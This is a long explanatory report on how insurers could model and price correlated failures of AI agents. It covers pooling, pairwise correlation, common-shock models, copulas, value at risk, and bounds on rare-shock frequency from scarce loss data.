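# Actuarial models of shared AI failures when loss data are scarce

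## Why pooling fails when AI systems fail together

Insurers use actuarial science, a branch of applied mathematics, to estimate future losses and decide what premium to charge and how much capital to hold against a bad year. Some insurers now apply it to artificial intelligence. Their customers include businesses that run AI agents, which are programs built on a large language model (LLM) that take actions such as paying an invoice or changing a customer's record. A wrong action can cost money immediately.

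Insuring one company against a mishap is fairly ordinary, but insuring many companies that have mishaps in the same month is much harder. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusion clauses. They found several products that advertise cover for hallucinations (false statements that an AI system makes up), but none that advertises cover for the many claims that would follow if one widely used AI model failed. The broker Aon has warned that failures at major technology providers could expose insurers to systemic losses (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*).

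### How pooling makes losses predictable

Actuaries split losses into frequency, the number of claims in a year, and severity, the cost of each claim. Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, write the year's total as

S = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N

where N is the random number of claims and each Y is the random cost of one. The standard model assumes that the costs are independent draws from one distribution, and that they do not depend on how many claims there are. The expected total is then the expected number of claims times the expected cost of one. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is E[N]·Var(Y) + Var(N)·E[Y]². The second term is the one to watch here. If the number of claims swings widely from year to year, so does the total, however well the insurer knows the cost of a typical claim.

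Pooling keeps an insurer's number of claims close to what it expects. *Economic basis of insurance*, a page of the internal manual of HMRC, the UK tax authority, gives an example in which thieves steal one car in ten each year. An insurer of ten cars expects to pay for one, but has about one chance in four of paying for two or more. An insurer of 100,000 cars will nearly always pay for between 9,800 and 10,200. (HMRC gives the chance of falling outside that range as about 1%, but the exact calculation gives about 3.5%.) This is the law of large numbers, and IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference material, lists independence of the risks as the first of the law's two basic requirements.

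The lecture notes *Pooling and Insurance* express the same idea as a formula. If each of n people independently loses an amount L with probability q, the variance of the average loss is q(1−q)L²/n. A person with a 1% chance of losing $10,000 has an expected loss of $100 and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of $995. If 100 such people share their losses equally, each still expects to pay $100, but the standard deviation drops to about $99.50.

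### An example portfolio

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each running one AI agent, and each agent has a 2% chance per year of a failure that costs one unit of money. For now, assume that every failure has its own causes. The whole 2% is then what actuaries could call the own failure probability (a), the yearly probability that a system fails for reasons other than an event it shares with other systems.

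The mean yearly loss is 20 units. The variance is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 19.6, so the standard deviation is about 4.4. To assess much worse years, insurers commonly use the one-in-200-year loss, or 99.5% value at risk, which is the amount that the yearly loss exceeds with probability 0.5%. For this portfolio it is about 32 units. Although the insurer has promised to pay up to 1,000 units, 20 units of premium and 12 of capital would cover its losses in all but the worst year in 200.

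Pooling may work reasonably well for much of the market. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that it can work for firms that build on or use other companies' AI models, because there are enough of them. The paper relies on exclusions and sub-limits in the contract to handle accumulation, the build-up of exposure to one event across many policies. These terms protect the insurer but leave the insured companies to bear the uncovered losses.

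### What a small correlation does to the pool

Now let the failures go together slightly. The pairwise correlation ρ is a number for how strongly two systems' failures go together, 0 if they have nothing to do with each other and 1 if both always fail in the same years. Give every loss the same variance σ² and every pair the same ρ. The variance of the sum of n losses then contains n terms of σ², one for each policy, and n(n−1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

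σ²[(1−ρ)/n + ρ]

*Hear Both Sides* (2026), a paper on debates between AI models, gives the same derivation and adds that ρ can stand for the average correlation when correlations differ between pairs. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) label the first term "diversifiable" and the second "floor". Adding policies shrinks the first term but not the floor, ρσ², because the floor does not depend on n.

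For yes-or-no failures the variance of the total is np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ], where p is each system's failure probability; *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) uses this form for AI agents that compete for a limited resource. In the example portfolio a correlation of just 0.01 multiplies the variance by about 11. The mean stays at 20 and the standard deviation rises from 4.4 to 14.7. Growth no longer helps much either:

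| Companies insured | Standard deviation as a share of the mean, independent failures | The same, with ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 70% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 70% |

With that correlation, losses from 100,000 companies are about as predictable for the insurer as losses from 100 independent ones. The University of Wisconsin essay *Dependence Modeling* points out that with perfect dependence, the standard deviation grows in proportion to n and pooling brings no benefit.

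Shared failures limit how much pooling can lower premiums. *The impact of systemic risk on the diversification benefits* (Busse, Dacorogna and Kratz, 2013) models policies that each have six chances a year of losing 10 units. The probability of each loss is one in six, rising to one in two in a crisis that hits all policies together. The paper calculates the risk loading, the part of the premium that pays investors for the capital behind the policy. Without crises, the loading falls from 3.0 units for a single policy to 0.032 per policy in a pool of 10,000. With a crisis in 1% of years, the loading in the pool of 10,000 is 2.837, although the expected loss per policy rises only from 10.00 to 10.20.

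They also tried a crisis that came once in 1,000 years. A loading based on the 99% value at risk stayed at its crisis-free level of about 0.03. A loading based on the average of all losses beyond that threshold rose to 0.323, almost nine times its crisis-free level. Value at risk is a cut-off point, and a sufficiently rare disaster can fall entirely beyond it. The one-in-200-year loss has the same weakness.

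The correlation ρ alone does not determine how large losses are in a bad year. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) treats agents built from the same base model as all sharing one outcome with probability ρ, and otherwise succeeding or failing independently. If the example portfolio follows that model with ρ = 0.01, all 1,000 agents fail together about once in 5,000 years. The standard deviation is 14.7, but the one-in-200-year loss is only about 32. If the failure probability instead varies from year to year around 2% (following a beta distribution, for example) and produces the same correlation, the standard deviation is again 14.7, but the one-in-200-year loss is above 70. An insurer therefore needs to know what kind of event makes the systems fail together.

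### Three sources of dependence

The most obvious cause of simultaneous failures is a shared component. In 2021 a fire destroyed a data centre of the French cloud company OVHcloud, and some customers also lost their backups, which were in the same building. Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, use the fire to introduce a model with a standard regime, in which claims arrive one at a time and pooling works, and a stressed regime, in which an outage hits every user of one provider. AI agents also share a component when they call the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many products build on, so one faulty update can reach all of them. Two Federal Reserve economists, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), prove in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that, in a simple model of this kind, the average loss in the worst years stays above the expected loss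 no matter how many agents there are.

Systems built by different companies can also make similar errors. For example, a new kind of forged document might get past the fraud filters of two banks that use rival suppliers. In a related experiment, Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs 64 trading scenarios, subtracted the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and true value, and compared what was left. Averaging over more models could not bring the variance of that remainder below 0.010, about half of a single model's 0.021. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, but sharing a provider made no significant difference.

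A real provider effect could easily have escaped notice in that last result, because seven models make only 21 pairs, the pairs overlap, and few of them can share a provider. The leftover behaviour is also not an insured failure, and a correlation of one half between trades gives little information about ρ in the example portfolio. The direction of the result does agree with research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen, which warned that losses can coincide across providers, as reported in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) and *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026).

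Finally, one system can pass its failure to another. For example, a purchasing agent might misread a stock figure and order a hundred times too much, and the supplier's agent might then accept the order and cancel deliveries to everyone else. The two agents need not share any component or weakness. Computer worms are an older example of such contagion, which Awiszus and colleagues call systemic risk. They distinguish it from systematic risk, which comes from common vulnerabilities, and idiosyncratic risk, which is specific to one policyholder. They think the usual actuarial methods can handle idiosyncratic and systematic risk, but that systemic risk requires models of networks.

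Nagaraj and Lee find that if agents copy their peers more in times of stress, a fleet acquires a risk that pooling cannot remove, even if every agent runs a different model and the shocks to them are independent. Using different suppliers would not help with this risk.

### The four quantities an estimate needs

A common shock is one event that makes many insured systems fail in the same period, such as a fire, a faulty update, or a forged document that every filter accepts. To estimate the loss from shared failures, an actuary needs four quantities in addition to each system's own failure probability.

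- Shock frequency (π) is the yearly probability that a common shock occurs.
- Share hit (s) is the fraction of exposed systems that fail when it does. If a faulty update disables 300 of the 1,000 agents in the example, s is 0.3.
- Loss per failure is the money lost when one system fails, set at one unit in the example. In a shock it may differ from its everyday value. Lopez and Nkameni let isolated outages last for independent lengths of time, but in a provider-wide outage the duration is common to all customers, so a long outage is expensive for everyone.
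- Spread factor (R) is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes in other systems. Nagaraj and Lee get theirs by multiplying the average number of connections per agent by the chance that a failure crosses a connection. Below 1, a chain of failures tends to die out; above 1, it can run through much of the network.

The expected yearly cost of a shock can be far smaller than the loss when one occurs. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) multiplies a shock probability of 1% by the number of customers and by $50,000 per customer, which in effect assumes that a shock hits every customer. For 100,000 customers, the expected cost is $50 million a year, but the shock costs nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $5 billion in the remaining one.

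In older lines of business, insurers estimate these quantities from past claims. A motor insurer divides its number of claims by the number of policy-years to get the frequency, and estimates the severity from the payments. The same records also contain shared losses. A hailstorm appears as several thousand claims with one date, and dividing them by the number of insured cars in its path gives the share hit. Counting such storms over some decades gives the shock frequency. In fire insurance, claims that list a neighbour's fire as the cause even give a spread factor. But evidence on shock frequency builds up more slowly than evidence on own failures. In one year, the 1,000 companies in the example provide 1,000 observations of own failures and one observation of whether a common shock occurred. Insuring another 1,000 companies doubles the evidence on own failures and adds nothing on how often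 shocks occur. For AI agents, loss data are scarce in any case. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) names the lack of a mature loss dataset as the main limitation, and *AI Insurability* (Eling, Jia and Wang) also calls historical data scarce.

### Two meanings of "model error"

The phrase "model error" is ambiguous in this field because the insured product and the actuary's calculation are both models. Leung and colleagues list a policy from the insurance firm Armilla that covers "AI Model Error Liability", meaning mistakes by the AI. An actuary who speaks of model error usually means that the loss calculation may be wrong. It is clearer to use "AI error rate" for how often an AI system gives a wrong output, in tests or in use, and "estimation uncertainty" for doubt about the parameters and form of the actuary's model.

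An AI system's error rate also differs from its own failure probability. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a year and gets 1% of them wrong makes 100 mistakes. Most of these may be caught or cost nothing, so the agent can still have only a 2% chance of a failure that leads to a claim.

Pooling does not reduce estimation uncertainty. If the true own failure probability in the example is 3%, the expected loss is 30 units and all 1,000 premiums are too low. Selling more policies at that price adds to the shortfall.

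## How actuarial models represent a common shock

An actuary who expects insured systems to fail together has to decide how to model that dependence before estimating any numbers. In the example portfolio, two models with the same correlation of 0.01 gave one-in-200-year losses of 32 and more than 70. Some models include the shared event, with a rate at which it occurs and a share of the systems it affects. Others model only the dependence between failures.

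### Shocks that strike several systems at once

Models of the event come from reliability engineering. Marshall and Olkin (1966), in *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution*, a report that became a journal article in 1967, considered a machine with two components. Shocks arrive at random but at constant average rates (as Poisson processes). Some destroy only the first component, at rate λ₁, some only the second, at rate λ₂, and some destroy both, at rate λ₁₂. If the components last for times X and Y, then

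P(X > x and Y > y) = exp[−λ₁x − λ₂y − λ₁₂·max(x, y)]

The maximum appears because both components survive only if no joint shock arrives before the later of the two times. The correlation between the two lifetimes is λ₁₂/(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₁₂), which is also the probability that both components fail at the same instant. Marshall and Olkin's example is a jet engine that explodes and destroys the engine next to it.

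A shock need not be fatal to every agent it reaches. Suppose that a shock reaches two AI agents once in 100 years on average, and that each agent then fails with probability one half, independently of the other. Both fail in a quarter of the shocks, only the first fails in another quarter, and only the second in another. The pair therefore behaves as if there were three kinds of fatal shock, each arriving once in 400 years on average: one fatal to both agents, one fatal only to the first, and one fatal only to the second. Marshall and Olkin show that a model with non-fatal shocks always gives the same distribution as a model with fatal shocks at suitably adjusted rates.

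To fit the model, an actuary needs the dates of failures and a record of which systems failed together. The number of rates makes fitting difficult. Three components need seven rates, one for each set of components that a shock could cause to fail, and n components need 2ⁿ − 1. For the 1,000 agents in the example, that number has 302 digits. Fitting is hard even for small groups, and Karlis (2003), in *ML Estimation for Multivariate Shock Models via an EM Algorithm*, attributes the rare use of such distributions in practice to numerical complexity.

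### Common Poisson shocks

Lindskog and McNeil (2003), in *Common Poisson Shock Models*, got round this by sorting shocks into a few types. Shocks of type e arrive λₑ times a year on average. Each one causes a loss of type j with probability pⱼ,ₑ, and causes losses of types j and k together with probability pⱼₖ,ₑ. The yearly loss counts Nⱼ and Nₖ then satisfy

E[Nⱼ] = Σ λₑ·pⱼ,ₑ

Cov(Nⱼ, Nₖ) = Σ λₑ·pⱼₖ,ₑ

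with both sums running over the types of shock. Two loss counts are independent only if no shock can cause both losses.

In one insurance example, windstorms cause an average of five losses a year in France and six in Germany, so the expected five-year total is 55. With no shared storms, the variance of that total is also 55. Including west European, central European and pan-European storms, while keeping the mean at 55, raises the variance to 85 if the two countries' losses are independent once a storm has arrived, and to 95 if they are as dependent as possible.

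They also applied the model to loans, with shocks to a single company, to a sector and to the whole economy. An insurer of AI agents could use a similar division: faults at one company, outages at one model provider, and weaknesses common to all models. For a single kind of shock that hits n similar systems, their variance formula reduces to

Var(N) − E[N] = n(n−1)·(λs)·s

Here s is the share of systems that a shock hits, and λs is the number of failures that shocks cause per system per year. If λs is fixed, the extra variance grows in proportion to s. Rare shocks that hit many systems are therefore riskier than frequent shocks that hit few, even when the average loss is the same.

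Lindskog and McNeil simulated 100,000 borrowers with 1,250 expected defaults a year. With no common shocks, the number of defaults exceeded 1,331 in 1% of the simulated years. When common shocks caused 20% of defaults the same threshold was 2,180, and when they caused all of them it was 2,948. In a second experiment, making shocks eight times as frequent and one eighth as severe lowered the threshold from 3,898 to 1,972. (The column headings of the published table appear to be the wrong way round. The figure of 1,331 fits a Poisson distribution with mean 1,250, so it must belong to the case without shocks.)

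The model needs an arrival rate for each type of shock and the probability that each type of shock causes each type of system to fail. Lindskog and McNeil suggest using past defaults to estimate the split between individual and shared causes, but they call calibration "a difficult and highly judgemental enterprise". They recommend the method mainly for rough assessments of portfolios about which little is known, which is broadly true of AI insurance.

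A shock can also change how much each failure costs. In the windstorm example, making the French and German loss sizes moderately dependent may have changed the tail of the total loss more than adding the common storms did. Later actuarial models apply the shock directly to claim amounts. Taylor and Vu (2021), in *Auto-balanced common shock claim models*, write each claim amount as a weighted sum of a shock shared by all lines of business, a shock shared within one line, and a component specific to that amount. Avanzi, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *On unbalanced data and common shock models in stochastic loss reserving*, favor this approach because it needs few parameters and lets an actuary name and monitor the source of dependence. They also warn that a shock of one fixed size barely affects large claims and overwhelms small ones. In a portfolio that mixes hospital groups with corner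 shops, it would be safer to scale the shock to each customer's usual loss.

### The example portfolio with a shock

Return to the 1,000 companies with one agent each, and let a common shock occur with probability π = 1% a year. (For rare shocks this is nearly the same as the rate λ.) When it comes, each agent fails with probability s = 50%, independently of the others. Each agent can also fail for its own reasons, with probability a. Its total yearly failure probability is

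p = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − πs)

To keep p at 2%, a has to be 1.51%. In an ordinary year each agent then fails with probability 1.51%, and about 15 of the 1,000 fail. In a shock year the probability is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − s) = 50.8%, and about 508 fail. The pairwise correlation is

ρ = π(1 − π)·[(1 − a)s]² / [p(1 − p)] = 0.0024/0.0196 ≈ 0.12

The mean loss is still 20 units, but the standard deviation rises from 4.4 to 49. The one-in-200-year loss is about 508 units. Shock years make up the worst 1% of years, so this is the median loss in a shock year. With independent failures, the insurer needed 12 units of capital on top of its premiums. It now needs 488, although no customer has become more likely to fail.

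The split between π and s matters as much as the formula suggests. A shock with π = 10% and s = 5% causes the same number of failures on average as the original shock, but the one-in-200-year loss is only about 77. If each failure in the original shock costs two units instead of one, because help is scarce when many failures happen at once, the one-in-200-year loss doubles to about 1,015, while the mean rises only from 20 to 25.

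### A failure rate that changes from year to year

Actuaries can also produce dependence without naming an event. In a mixed Poisson model, all systems share a failure rate Θ that differs randomly between years, and given Θ the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution with mean nΘ. The variance of the number of failures is

Var(N) = n·E[Θ] + n²·Var(Θ)

The first term comes from ordinary chance and the second from the shared rate. If Θ has a gamma distribution, N has a negative binomial distribution, a standard choice for claim counts. The credit model CreditRisk+ is similar, with gamma-distributed economic factors that raise or lower every borrower's default rate. The gamma model's parameters are the mean and variance of Θ, which an actuary can estimate from a series of yearly claim counts. The series has to be long because each year reflects only one value of Θ.

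The shock portfolio is itself a mixture in which Θ takes two values, 1.51% in 99 years out of 100 and 50.8% in the other. Θ could instead follow a beta distribution, which is smoother and keeps Θ between 0 and 1. With the same mean of 2% and the same pairwise correlation, this gives different losses, and the one-in-200-year loss is about 307.

### Copulas

A copula is a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one and specifies how the variables depend on each other. An actuary can first estimate each system's failure probability and then choose the copula.

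The one-factor Gaussian copula gives every system a hidden score

Xᵢ = √r·Z + √(1 − r)·εᵢ

where Z is a normally distributed factor common to all systems, εᵢ is a normally distributed part that belongs to one system, and the latent correlation r sets the weight of the common factor. System i fails if its score falls below Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the normal distribution function. For p = 2% the cut-off is −2.05. In credit models the score stands for the value of a company's assets, and the company defaults when the assets are worth less than its debts. Once Z has taken a value z, systems fail independently, each with probability

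p(z) = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √r·z) / √(1 − r)]

The model requires only each system's failure rate and how often pairs of systems fail in the same period, which is probably a large part of its appeal.

The latent correlation r differs from the correlation ρ between the yes-or-no failures. In the example, r has to be about 0.44 to produce a ρ of 0.12. An actuary who used 0.12 as r would get a one-in-200-year loss of about 110, but the correct figure for this copula is 325. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, reports making the same mistake in an earlier version of the analysis, with a result wrong by a factor of more than ten.

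The Gaussian copula has no tail dependence, the tendency of extreme outcomes to occur together in the limit of ever more extreme outcomes. Take an event so bad that it strikes one system with a tiny probability u, and ask how likely the other system is to suffer an equally rare event in the same year. For any r below 1, the answer shrinks to zero as u does. The Clayton copula behaves differently. For two systems it is

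C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ)

where C(u, v) is the probability that the first system has an outcome among its worst fraction u and the second among its worst fraction v. The single parameter θ is positive, and larger values mean stronger dependence. As u shrinks, the conditional probability approaches 2^(−1/θ) and stays above zero. An actuary can set θ from the same pair data as r, but seeing the limit itself would take records of joint outcomes far rarer than the failures being insured.

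With θ at about 0.24, the Clayton copula also gives the example portfolio a 2% failure rate and a correlation of 0.12, and its tail dependence is about 6%. The four models give the following approximate losses.

| Loss exceeded once in | Common shock | Gaussian copula | Clayton copula | Beta failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 25 | 179 | 183 | 190 |
| 200 years | 508 | 325 | 323 | 307 |
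| 1,000 years | 528 | 502 | 483 | 432 |
| 10,000 years | 544 | 715 | 672 | 580 |

None of the four models is the most cautious at every level. At one in 50 years, the shock model gives by far the smallest loss, because in that model such a year is just a slightly unlucky ordinary one. The other three give larger losses because they spread the shared risk over many moderately bad years. At one in 200, the shock model gives the largest loss. At one in 10,000, it again gives the smallest, because the shock never hits much more than half the agents and the other models have no such limit.

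Tail dependence makes surprisingly little difference. The Clayton and Gaussian columns stay close throughout, although only the Clayton copula has tail dependence. Both copulas give the same probability that a pair fails together at a failure rate of 2%, which is far above the near-zero rates where they differ most.

### Why pairwise correlation does not fix the joint failure rate

The four columns have the same failure rate and pairwise correlation, but their results differ. An example with three systems proves that this difference is not specific to this portfolio. Chen uses the example for language models that answer the same question, but calls the underlying mathematics classical.

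Let systems A and B each fail with probability one half, like two independent coin tosses. Consider two possible rules for system C:

- C fails when exactly one of A and B fails.
- C fails when A and B either both fail or both survive.

Under either rule C fails half the time. Under either rule, too, knowing what happened to A alone gives no information about C, so A and C fail together with probability one quarter, and so do B and C. Every failure rate and every pairwise correlation is the same under both rules (the correlations are all zero). The number of failures still differs completely:

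| Systems failing | Probability under the first rule | Probability under the second rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/4 |

The joint failure rate, or how often all systems in the group fail in the same period, is zero under the first rule and 25% under the second. Any formula that uses only failure rates and pairwise correlations gives the same result for both rules.

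Pair data also leave the probability of larger joint failures undetermined at realistic failure rates. In the example portfolio, two given agents fail in the same year with probability 0.28%. The probability that three given agents all fail in the same year could then be anywhere from zero to 0.28% without changing the pair data. The shock model gives 0.13%. With 1,000 agents, models that fit the same pair data can differ far more.

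Credit analysts ran into this problem with loan portfolios. Frey and McNeil (2001) showed that, given each borrower's default probability, the copula of the hidden scores determines the distribution of the number of defaults. In their simulations, the risk of extreme loss differed between copulas even when the correlations between the scores were equal. Frey, McNeil and Nyfeler conclude in *Copulas and credit models* that default correlation is a poor way to specify such a model. In *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, Frey and McNeil (2003) rewrote hidden-score models as mixtures like those above, which makes the models' assumptions easier to compare. The later section on other fields covers how the Gaussian copula fared in credit markets.

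### How the Gaussian copula loses the shared event

A copula fitted to pairs gets the pairs right by construction. Its error grows with the size of the group. This is easiest to see when a shock hits everyone. Set s to 100% and keep π = 1% and p = 2%, so that own failures have a probability of 1.01%. The probability that all m systems in a group fail in the same year is

π + (1 − π)·aᵐ

As m grows, the second term quickly approaches zero and the total approaches π, so even in a very large group, all its members fail together about once in a century.

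For the Gaussian copula, Chen writes the same probability as an average of p(z)ᵐ over the common factor Z, weighted by how likely each value z is. Because p(z) is below 1 for every z, p(z)ᵐ shrinks towards zero as m grows. Larger groups can therefore fail completely only in years when Z is more extreme, and those years are rarer. In this case, a latent correlation of about 0.86 gives pairs of systems the same joint failure rate as the shock model, 1.01%. The probability that all ten systems in a group fail is 1.00% in the shock model but about 0.28% in the copula. The copula's figure falls to 0.07% for 100 systems and about 0.02% for 1,000, which is about once in 4,000 years, compared with once a century in the shock model.

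The Clayton copula has the tail dependence that the Gaussian copula lacks, but its joint failure rate also falls to zero as the group grows. Matched to the same pairs (θ about 1), it gives a rate of about 0.20% for ten systems, 0.02% for 100 and 0.002% for 1,000, lower than the Gaussian copula each time. The rate falls to zero under both copulas because neither includes a single event with a fixed probability that makes every system fail. Chen illustrates this with a simulation that uses a Gaussian copula to approximate other kinds of dependence. The Gaussian model understated the joint failure rate of 53 systems fourfold when the true dependence was Clayton, with a tail dependence of 0.71, and more than ten-million-fold when the truth contained a common shock with a probability of 5%. Both factors are probably too large, because the simulation appears to have used the yes-or-no correlation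 as if it were the latent one, but this error is unlikely to explain the difference between them. The section on tests covers Chen's measurements of joint failures in real language models.

In the original example, where a shock hits only half the agents, all 1,000 essentially never fail together under any of the models. The models differ in the fraction of agents that fail. As the portfolio grows, this fraction approaches about 1.5% in ordinary years and 51% in shock years under the shock model. Under the Gaussian copula, it spreads smoothly between zero and one, with no cluster near one half corresponding to shock years.

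The two models also differ in quiet years. The shock model gives about 15 failures in a typical year, with little variation. Under the matched Gaussian copula, half of all years have about three failures or fewer, while other years have dozens. Ten consecutive years with 12 to 18 failures each would therefore be strong evidence against this copula, but would provide almost no evidence about whether the shock frequency is 1% or zero.

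### When the shock falls beyond the cut-off

If π falls from 1% to 0.4%, s stays at 50%, and the own failure probability rises to 1.80%, each agent still fails 2% of the time. The one-in-200-year loss, however, drops from 508 to 32, the same as for a portfolio with no shock. The shock still causes a loss of about 509 units when it happens, but it now happens once in 250 years instead of once in 100.

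This happens because the one-in-200-year loss is the cut-off for the worst 0.5% of possible years, ranked by loss. With π = 1%, the shock years fill the worst 1%, so the cut-off falls in the middle of them. With π = 0.4%, they fill only the worst 0.4%, so the cut-off falls among the worst of the ordinary years. Almost no year has a loss between about 40 and 450 units, so the one-in-200-year loss jumps across that gap as π rises past 0.5%. For the same reason, the 99% value at risk did not reflect Busse and colleagues' once-in-1,000-years crisis.

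Tail value at risk is the average loss in all the years beyond the cut-off, here the worst 0.5%. It behaves better:

| Shock frequency | One-in-200-year loss | Average loss in the worst 0.5% of years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 508 | 520 |
| 0.4% | 32 | 414 |
| No shock | 32 | 34 |

At π = 0.4%, four fifths of the years in that average are shock years, with losses of about 509 units, and one fifth are bad ordinary years, with losses of about 34. Below π = 0.5%, each extra 0.1 percentage points of shock frequency adds about 95 units to the average. An error in π therefore causes a roughly proportional error in the average rather than a sudden jump.

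The jump can also make a seemingly prudent rule unsafe. Lindskog and McNeil advise that, to be conservative, an actuary should err towards low shock frequencies and high shares hit. Suppose the best guess for the example is π = 0.6% and s = 50%, and the actuary follows the advice by moving to π = 0.4% and s = 75%. Shocks still cause the same number of failures on average, but a shock year is now much worse. Tail value at risk rises from about 513 to 610, but the one-in-200-year loss falls from about 493 to 31. The advice works for variance and tail value at risk, but an insurer that sets capital by value at risk could follow it and end up with almost no capital for the shock.

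### What is left to estimate

An insurer can estimate a, and perhaps the pairwise correlation, from its own claims. Estimating the shock takes broader data, even in established lines of business. *The Common Shock Model for Correlated Insurance Losses* (2007) pools data from several insurers to estimate the size of shocks to claim numbers and claim costs. Shock models explicitly include three of the four quantities: the shock frequency π, the share hit s and the loss per failure. They help to set these by showing how much each one matters and by separating π from s, which a correlation does not do, but the values have to come from elsewhere. The models do not help with the spread factor R, because their failures arrive together and none causes another. Lindskog and McNeil suggest that the default of an important company could be treated as another kind of shock. That would include the spread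 in s, but the modeller would have to know in advance how far it goes.

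## Estimating a rare shared event from few or no losses

Suppose the insurer in the example has run its portfolio for three years. Its records cover 3,000 policy-years (one per company per year) and contain about 60 failures. If the failures are independent, the standard error of the estimated failure rate, roughly its typical distance from the true rate, is √(0.02 × 0.98/3,000), or 0.26 percentage points. The insurer can then be fairly sure that the true rate is between 1.5% and 2.5%.

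A common shock either happens in a year or does not, so the same three years of records contain only three observations of whether one occurred, however many companies the insurer covers. With a shock frequency π of 1%, there is a 97% chance that all three years pass without a shock. The insurer then sees about 45 failures instead of 60 and estimates a failure rate of 1.5%, which is the own failure probability. The remaining half a percentage point, which comes from shocks, does not appear in the data, although it accounts for nearly all the capital the insurer needs.

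### How much a clean record proves

Three years without a shock do not show that π is zero. They do make very high values of π implausible, and an upper confidence bound expresses how high is too high. If every year has the same π and the years are independent, the probability of n clean years is (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of π at which that probability falls to 5%:

π_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

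| Years without a shock | 95% upper bound on π |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 598 | 0.5% |

The last row matters because the one-in-200-year loss in the example drops from about 500 units to 32 once π falls below 0.5%. To justify the smaller figure from its clean record alone, an insurer would need 598 clean years, with π constant throughout. Even at 50% confidence, three clean years still allow a π of 21%, and the insurer would need 139 to get below 0.5%.

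A single shock in ten years would also leave the annual probability uncertain, with a 95% upper bound of 39% and a corresponding lower bound of 0.5%.

An actuary could easily make the mistake of putting 3,000 policy-years into the formula instead of three years. This would give a bound of 0.1%, more than 600 times too low.

### Counting releases or providers instead of years

The bound can also be calculated per release or per provider-year. Suppose the 1,000 companies use four model providers, each provider releases five new versions a year, and every shock starts with one faulty release. Three years without a shock then amount to 60 releases without one, which gives a 95% upper bound of 4.9% per release. The same three years are 12 provider-years without a shock, which gives a bound of 22% per provider-year.

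These bounds are lower, but the insurer needs the probability of any shock in a year. With 20 releases a year, each faulty with probability 4.9%, the chance of at least one faulty release is 63%, the same as before. The calculation for four providers also gives 63%. Dividing the same three years into smaller pieces adds no information about how often any shock occurs.

Counting by release can still be useful. A fault at one provider reaches only that provider's customers, perhaps 250 of the 1,000. The insurer can also count releases from before it sold its first policy. If it could show that 600 earlier releases caused no failure of the relevant kind, the bound would fall to 0.5% per release and 9.5% per year, the same as after 30 years without such a failure.

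These estimates assume that releases fail independently and with the same probability. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, also require independence when pooling several years of loan data. They say simple pooling fails for long-term loans because the same borrower appears in the pool year after year. Successive releases from one AI provider probably have a similar problem because they share code and training data, so five releases may provide little more information than one.

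Independence between providers is a stronger assumption. If it held, the bound on all four providers failing in the same year would be 0.22⁴, or about 0.24%. Reaching that bound by counting years would take more than 1,200 years of data. The bound is tighter only because it assumes that the providers share no weaknesses, and whether they do is one of the things the insurer wanted to find out.

### Credibility: borrowing from the group

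Actuaries have long dealt with thin data by borrowing from similar risks. Credibility is the weight they give to observed experience as against a prior estimate, and the Bühlmann–Straub model of 1970 is a standard way to calculate it. Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007), in *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory*, apply it to banks' losses from events such as fraud and system failures. Each member of a group has its own true rate, which nobody observes directly. The model estimates it as

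estimate = α × (member's own average) + (1 − α) × (group average)

α = w/(w + σ²/τ²)

Here w is the amount of data on the member, σ² is the variance due to chance in one unit of that data, and τ² is the variance of the true rates across the group. A member's own record gets more weight when it is longer or less noisy, or when true rates differ more across the group.

If failure rates in the example portfolio differ between industries with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points around 2%, the ratio σ²/τ² is about 780. An industry with 100 insured companies has 300 policy-years after three years, so its own record gets a weight of 28%. If it had 12 failures, a rate of 4%, the insurer would estimate its true rate at about 2.6%.

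The model also works for the size of losses. In a numerical example, Bühlmann and colleagues take a bank with ten categories of loss and ten losses above $1 million in each. They estimate a tail parameter for each category, where a lower value means that very large losses are more common. Estimated separately, the parameters range from 1.28 to 6.96, mostly because ten losses are too few for a reliable estimate. Giving each category's own data a credibility weight of about 0.45 narrows the range to between 2.32 and 4.86. An insurer with a handful of claims for each kind of AI failure could estimate the loss per failure in the same way.

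The shock frequency is harder to estimate with this model, which assumes that the members of the group are independent, because a common shock makes them dependent. Actuaries also normally estimate the group average and τ² from the group's own data, and both estimates are zero if no member has ever recorded a shock. Bühlmann and colleagues suggest modelling common shocks as separate processes, but the frequency of those shocks must still be estimated another way.

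### Updating a prior of 1% a year

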